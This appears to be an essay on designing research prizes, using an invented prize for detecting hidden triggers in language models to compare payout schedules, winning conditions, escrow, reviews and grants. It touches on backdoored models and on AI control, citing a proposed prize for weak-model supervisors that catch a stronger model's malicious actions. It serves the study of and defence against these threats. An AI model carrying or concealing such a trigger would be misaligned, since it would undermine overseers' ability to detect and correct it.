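A sponsor can still compare payout schedules on paper. Suppose it is willing to keep a prize open for five years for a method that finds hidden triggers in language models the method's inventors have never seen. This is a harder version of Jane Street's puzzle.

In this invented case, the problem has a 50 percent chance of being feasible. If it is, a year-long attempt succeeds 40 percent of the time. Every attempt costs the same amount, either $60,000 or $150,000. Solvers know the amount, but the sponsor considers the two equally likely. One new team hears about the prize each year, sees all the past attempts and decides whether to spend that year on the problem.

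Each failure lowers the belief that the problem is feasible, according to the formula given earlier, so the next team needs a larger payout.

| Failed attempts so far | Belief that the problem is feasible | Payout needed if an attempt costs $60,000 | Payout needed if it costs $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $300,000 | $750,000 |
| 1 | 38% | $400,000 | $1 million |
| 2 | 26% | $567,000 | $1.42 million |
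| 3 | 18% | $844,000 | $2.11 million |
| 4 | 11% | $1.31 million | $3.27 million |

The sponsor is considering three schedules, with payouts in thousands of dollars.

| Schedule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Chance of a solution | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 850 | 850 | 850 | 850 | 850 | 32% | 270 |
| Rising | 300 | 450 | 600 | 850 | 1,100 | 38% | 248 |
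| Falling | 1,100 | 850 | 600 | 450 | 300 | 30% | 293 |

If attempts are cheap, up to four teams try under the flat or the rising schedule, which gives a 44 percent chance of a solution. The falling schedule attracts at most three teams, because by the fourth year it pays $450,000, less than the $844,000 the fourth team needs.

If attempts are expensive, the flat and falling schedules each attract one team, in the first year. Under the rising schedule, nobody tries for three years, so nobody is discouraged by the time the payout reaches $850,000. One team then tries in the fourth year and, if it fails, another tries in the fifth. This raises the chance of a solution from 20 to 32 percent. The rising schedule also costs less on average, because an early success by a team with low costs earns only $300,000.

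But the rising schedule's extra solutions come late. After three years, the chance of a solution is 30 percent under the flat schedule and 20 percent under the rising one. The two chances become equal in the fourth year, and the rising schedule's is higher only from the fifth. If a solution loses more than about 13 percent of its value each year, the flat schedule produces more value. For a solution initially worth $2 million, counting the payments as a cost raises that threshold to about 16 percent. A flat payout of $1.1 million would give the same 38 percent chance as the rising schedule, and solutions would tend to come sooner, but the average payment would be $415,000.

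Small errors in the sponsor's estimates matter most under the flat schedule.

| Chance of a solution | Flat | Rising | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 32% | 38% | 30% |
| Attempts cost a fifth less | 38% | 39% | 36% |
| Attempts cost a fifth more | 20% | 32% | 26% |
| Chance of feasibility is 40%, not 50% | 16% | 24% | 21% |

If attempts cost a fifth more than estimated, an expensive team needs $900,000 even before anyone has failed, so the flat payout of $850,000 never attracts one. The other two schedules reach $1.1 million at some point, which protects them against underestimated costs.

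### When a team can choose its year

So far each team has had to use its own year or drop out. Now suppose there is only one team, which can start in any year and stop whenever it likes. Each attempt costs $60,000, and the team values later money as much as money today. The table shows its expected profit.

| Starting year | Flat | Rising | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $185,000 | $9,000 | $216,000 |
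| 2 | $185,000 | $85,000 | $134,000 |
| 3 | $184,000 | $152,000 | $66,000 |
| 4 | $164,000 | $194,000 | $30,000 |
| 5 | $110,000 | $160,000 | $0 |

Under the rising schedule the team waits until the fourth year, which leaves time for only two attempts. The chance of a solution drops from 44 to 32 percent, and the sponsor's average payment rises from $194,000 to $302,000. A team that valued money 10 percent less for each year of delay would still wait until the fourth year.

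Under the rising schedule, a lone team whose attempts cost $150,000 would wait until the fifth year and try once. This lowers the chance of a solution, averaged over the two possible costs, from 38 percent to 26 percent. The chance is still 32 percent under the flat schedule and 30 percent under the falling one. So even before counting the delay, the rising schedule beats the flat one only if the sponsor puts the chance that a lone team can wait like this below about 50 percent.

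Rivals would shorten the wait, as in the auction example, but the payout rises very fast under this schedule. A team with a working method in the first year would do better to hold it back unless it thought there was at least a one in three chance each year that somebody else would claim the prize first.

In the first comparison, the falling schedule did worse than the flat one on both chance and cost because no team could respond to it by starting sooner. It doesn't do much better with the lone team, since even slight impatience would make that team start at once under a flat payout. But if attempts get 25 percent cheaper each year, the team waits until the second year under the flat schedule and starts immediately under the falling one, making up to four attempts either way. The sponsor then gets the same 44 percent chance a year earlier, for about $15,000 more on average. A falling payout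 is therefore useful only where solvers can postpone their work or choose how hard to work.

### Fix the winning condition

A sponsor has to decide what counts as success before it can estimate cost or feasibility. Challenge Works' *A Guide to Challenge Prizes* (2026) says designing a prize typically takes three to nine months. It advises sponsors to ask potential entrants to comment on the rules, set the judging criteria before launch, and stick to them.

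To reward methods for finding hidden triggers, the sponsor could train 20 new models, each with one trigger, and pay for a method that finds at least 14 of them. A method that finds 80 percent of triggers on average would have a 91 percent chance of passing, and one that finds half would have a 6 percent chance. But with five tries, each on a new set of models, the weaker method would have a 26 percent chance of passing at least once, so the rules need to limit the number of tries. The test should also include some models without triggers, so that a method that reports a trigger in every model fails.

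The same approach could work for AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. OscarD suggests a prize for using a weak model to build a supervisor that catches a stronger model's malicious actions. The rules would set a minimum reliability and a maximum amount of computation.

If the judges want to reject an entry that meets the winning condition, or pay for one that doesn't, the condition is wrong. A sponsor can look for this problem before launch by asking which valuable results would win nothing. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The fund said it might be focusing on the wrong aspects of the problem, but a reader pointed out that proving this would not win any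 of the prizes.

### Name the main ignorance

Wu writes that "a lack of success is ambiguous", so the sponsor should decide before launch which uncertainty matters most and what evidence would reduce it. In the invented case, the cost of an attempt is the most important uncertainty. The first team needs $300,000 if attempts are cheap and $750,000 if they are expensive. Two failures change the amount a team with cheap attempts needs by less than that difference.

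The pattern of entries can show that the sponsor has misidentified the main uncertainty. If the sponsor was worried about cost, but teams register, spend the money and fail, then feasibility or the success rate is the larger problem. If the sponsor was worried about feasibility and nobody registers, the problem is more likely to be the payout or the publicity.

### Choose the shape

A rising payout works well if the cost of solving the problem is very uncertain, several teams compete, and a late solution is still valuable. If teams are more likely to give up than to wait, the payout can be flat and large enough to cover the cost of the last attempt the sponsor wants teams to make. The payout should fall over time only if teams have a reason to delay, such as rapidly falling research costs.

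For hidden triggers, a flat payout looks like the best choice. Real teams aren't limited to one year each, and cheaper AI gives them a reason to wait. A method for finding triggers could easily lose more than 13 percent of its value each year as developers move on to different models. The sponsor could offer somewhat more than $850,000 in case the cost estimate is too low.

A sponsor who still prefers a rising payout can shorten the delay by asking teams to register. If nobody registers at $300,000 in the first year, attempts must be expensive, and the sponsor can raise the prize straight to $850,000 in the second year and $1.1 million in the third. The chance of a solution is still 38 percent, but teams with high costs start two years earlier. The flat schedule then produces more value only if a solution loses more than about 30 percent of its value each year. However, a patient team with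 low costs could put off registering to get a larger prize, so the rule works only if teams can't wait.

Registration dates help show whether the schedule has the wrong shape. If teams under a rising schedule ask detailed questions in the first year but register only after the payout rises, they are probably waiting for the larger payout. Under a falling schedule, a burst of early entries followed by none suggests that the payout dropped before slower teams could finish.

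### Choose sharing and disclosure

A public winner-takes-all contest would be best for the invented case, because teams work one after another and the contest ends at the first success. Marina Halac told Columbia Business School that most people assume this kind of contest is best. If several teams worked at once and doubted that the problem was feasible, however, the sponsor should consider hiding successes and sharing the prize.

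The sponsor should still publish the details of failed attempts. The 40 percent success rate depends on each new team trying something different, and a team that unknowingly repeats a failed method has no chance. Publication does little to discourage entrants, who can already infer from the open prize that earlier teams failed. OscarD suggests rewarding promising failures as well as partial results. Paying $10,000 for a careful report on each failure would add about $17,000 to the average cost of the flat schedule.

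If two entries in a row fail in the same way, that suggests the reports are too vague or nobody is reading them. A team that reports good early results and then stops reporting may be protecting its lead, and the sponsor could respond by paying more for publishing.

### Lock up the money

If solvers think there is a 15 percent chance that the sponsor won't pay, a flat $850,000 prize is worth $722,500 to them. No expensive team enters, cheap teams stop after three failures instead of four, and the chance of a solution falls from 32 to 20 percent.

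The Future Fund's prizes are an example of this. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, while the contest was still open. The fund's staff resigned, and Nick Beckstead, who had worked there, wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. One entrant had already spent a couple of weeks on research and planned to spend five more (Arel, 2022, *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?*). Open Philanthropy then ran a replacement contest and paid a total of $225,000 to six winning entries (*Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). The Future Fund had offered more than twice as much for a single argument that moved one of its main estimates far enough.

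Section 3719 of Title 15 of the US Code sets a useful standard for federal agencies. An agency can't announce a prize until Congress has appropriated the whole sum or an outside funder has committed it in writing. Appropriated prize money stays available until the agency spends it. The agency can increase the prize later only if it has secured the extra money and announces the increase in the same way as the original prize.

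An agency using the rising schedule would presumably need to have the full $1.1 million available on the first day, more than four times the average payment. Its head would also have to approve any award above $1 million. A flat $850,000 prize needs a smaller reserve and avoids that approval.

A private sponsor can follow the same standard by giving the money to an independent third party before launch. OscarD advises using a reputable organisation with a very low risk of bankruptcy. Entrants should worry if the sponsor can't say who holds the money, or if the rules let it withdraw the offer whenever it likes. The Future Fund reserved the right to change or discontinue its prizes after three months.

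### Set review dates

A prize can become pointless while it is still open. In 2006 XPRIZE launched a $10 million contest to sequence 100 human genomes quickly, accurately and for no more than $10,000 each. By 2013 the industry had passed those targets, and XPRIZE cancelled the contest. The organisers had tried to save it by lowering the maximum cost to $1,000 per genome. Only two teams signed up after recruitment began in 2011, according to Drug Discovery News' *X Prize Foundation nixes genetics-oriented prize*, which was a good reason to ask whether the prize was still useful.

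For the hidden-trigger prize, the sponsor could review the payout at the end of each year. It would first run the best available AI models on the test, then compare the payout needed for another attempt with the value of a solution. If a solution is worth $2 million and each attempt costs $150,000, the sponsor should stop after three failures, because the next team would need a payout of $2.11 million. If each attempt instead costs $60,000, a fifth attempt needs a payout of $1.31 million, which is still less than the solution is worth.

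The rules should state what a review can change. Since an attempt takes a year, any cut to the prize should come with at least a year's notice, so that the prize doesn't shrink for work a team has already started. The rules should also say whether the sponsor can close the prize if an ordinary AI model passes the test.

A review can leave a prize open without setting a deadline. Challenge Works kept an £8 million prize for a rapid test for bacterial infections open for almost a decade, though it was unsure whether anyone would win, and a winner emerged in 2024. That prize had a clear goal, and doctors still needed the test.

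If reviews keep ending in a short extension that the leading team requested, they have become negotiations. A sponsor should also be suspicious if several reviews in a row change nothing and nobody can say what evidence would have changed the decision.

### What grants would buy instead

The sponsor could give the money as grants. The Alignment Project, a coalition of funders that includes the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60 for a total of £27 million, or about £450,000 per project, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients can also get computing credits and expert advice, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

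If a funder could recognise capable teams and check their costs, grants would be cheaper than the prize in the invented case. The attempts that the flat schedule attracts cost $168,000 on average, while the sponsor pays $270,000, and the difference is the solvers' profit. Grants lose this advantage if about three in eight go to teams with no real chance of success, or if low-cost teams can pretend to have high costs, because the funder would then pay $307,000 for the same attempts.

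The choice therefore depends largely on how well the funder can pick teams. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists a proposal's feasibility and the team's expertise and track record as criteria. These make sense for a grant, but a prize doesn't need them, and they count against outsiders and anyone working on a problem that may have no solution.

Applying for grants also takes time. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) cites an estimate that academic researchers spend about 15 percent of their time raising money. At most 7.5 percent of the Alignment Project's applicants succeeded, while the first team in the invented contest has a 20 percent chance of winning. But an unsuccessful grant applicant loses only the time spent applying, whereas an unsuccessful team in the contest loses $60,000 or $150,000.

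Grants can pay for work that has no winning condition. One of the 60 projects, led by a group including the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, applies the economics of incentives and information to controlling advanced AI. Resolution, an alignment research organisation, received a much larger grant in 2026. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the money is for progress towards more reliable alignment, or for finding evidence of why alignment is hard. A sponsor would struggle to write rules for a prize that rewarded either result.

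At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, £27 million could back about 41 prizes of $850,000. If they all had the same odds as the invented case, teams would win about 13 of them, and roughly $24 million would remain unspent. But 41 important alignment problems with a test as clear as the one for hidden triggers would be hard to find, so grants are the better default for the rest of the field.

Grant programmes can be as unpredictable as prizes. AISI announced that applications for the next round would open in the summer, but the project's website later said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

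### Paying part of the cost up front

Even when a prize is large enough to pay off on average, a team may not be able to afford the gamble. In the invented case, the first expensive team has an 80 percent chance of losing $150,000. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* notes that researchers short of money are expected to invest less in new work far from their past work. An open prize is supposed to attract that kind of work.

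Economic models support combining upfront funding with prizes. Fu, Lu and Lu (2012), in *Incentivizing R&D*, study a sponsor who divides a budget between a prize and subsidies that make the competing firms more efficient. The sponsor does best by using both, and should put a larger share of the budget into subsidies when the innovation is harder. In their model, though, the sponsor wants better products from a contest and doesn't face the risk that the problem is impossible. *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021) considers a funder with a limited budget who can cut researchers' costs in advance or reward them afterwards. Without prizes, the funder must accept less novel research than it would like.

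In the invented case, the sponsor could pay each year's team $50,000 in advance and cut the flat prize from $850,000 to $500,000. The chance of a solution would then be 33 percent and the average total payment $282,000, almost the same as before. But many more teams could afford to try, because each would risk only $10,000 or $100,000 of its own money.

Some teams may take the advance and do no work. If two such teams collected it for every team that did the work, the average total would rise to $514,000. The sponsor can limit this by paying in instalments. The Alignment Project pays its grants monthly in arrears, after recipients report on their milestones, and considers a single advance payment only in exceptional cases. A team paid this way needs savings to cover about a month of work instead of a year.

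Sponsors of real prizes often spend a substantial share of the money before anyone wins. Challenge Works gave promising teams three rounds of seed funding during the contest for the infection test. In an earlier contest on shifting electricity demand, each of the five finalists received £10,000 and the winner £50,000, so half the money went to finalists. These examples show that sponsors can combine early funding with a final prize, but not how many teams would have stayed in without the early money.

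A sponsor can also provide computing credits instead of cash. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models that anyone can download, which could cover much of the cost of practising on models with planted triggers. Credits are harder to divert than cash, but they don't pay salaries, so a team without savings would still need part of the advance in cash.
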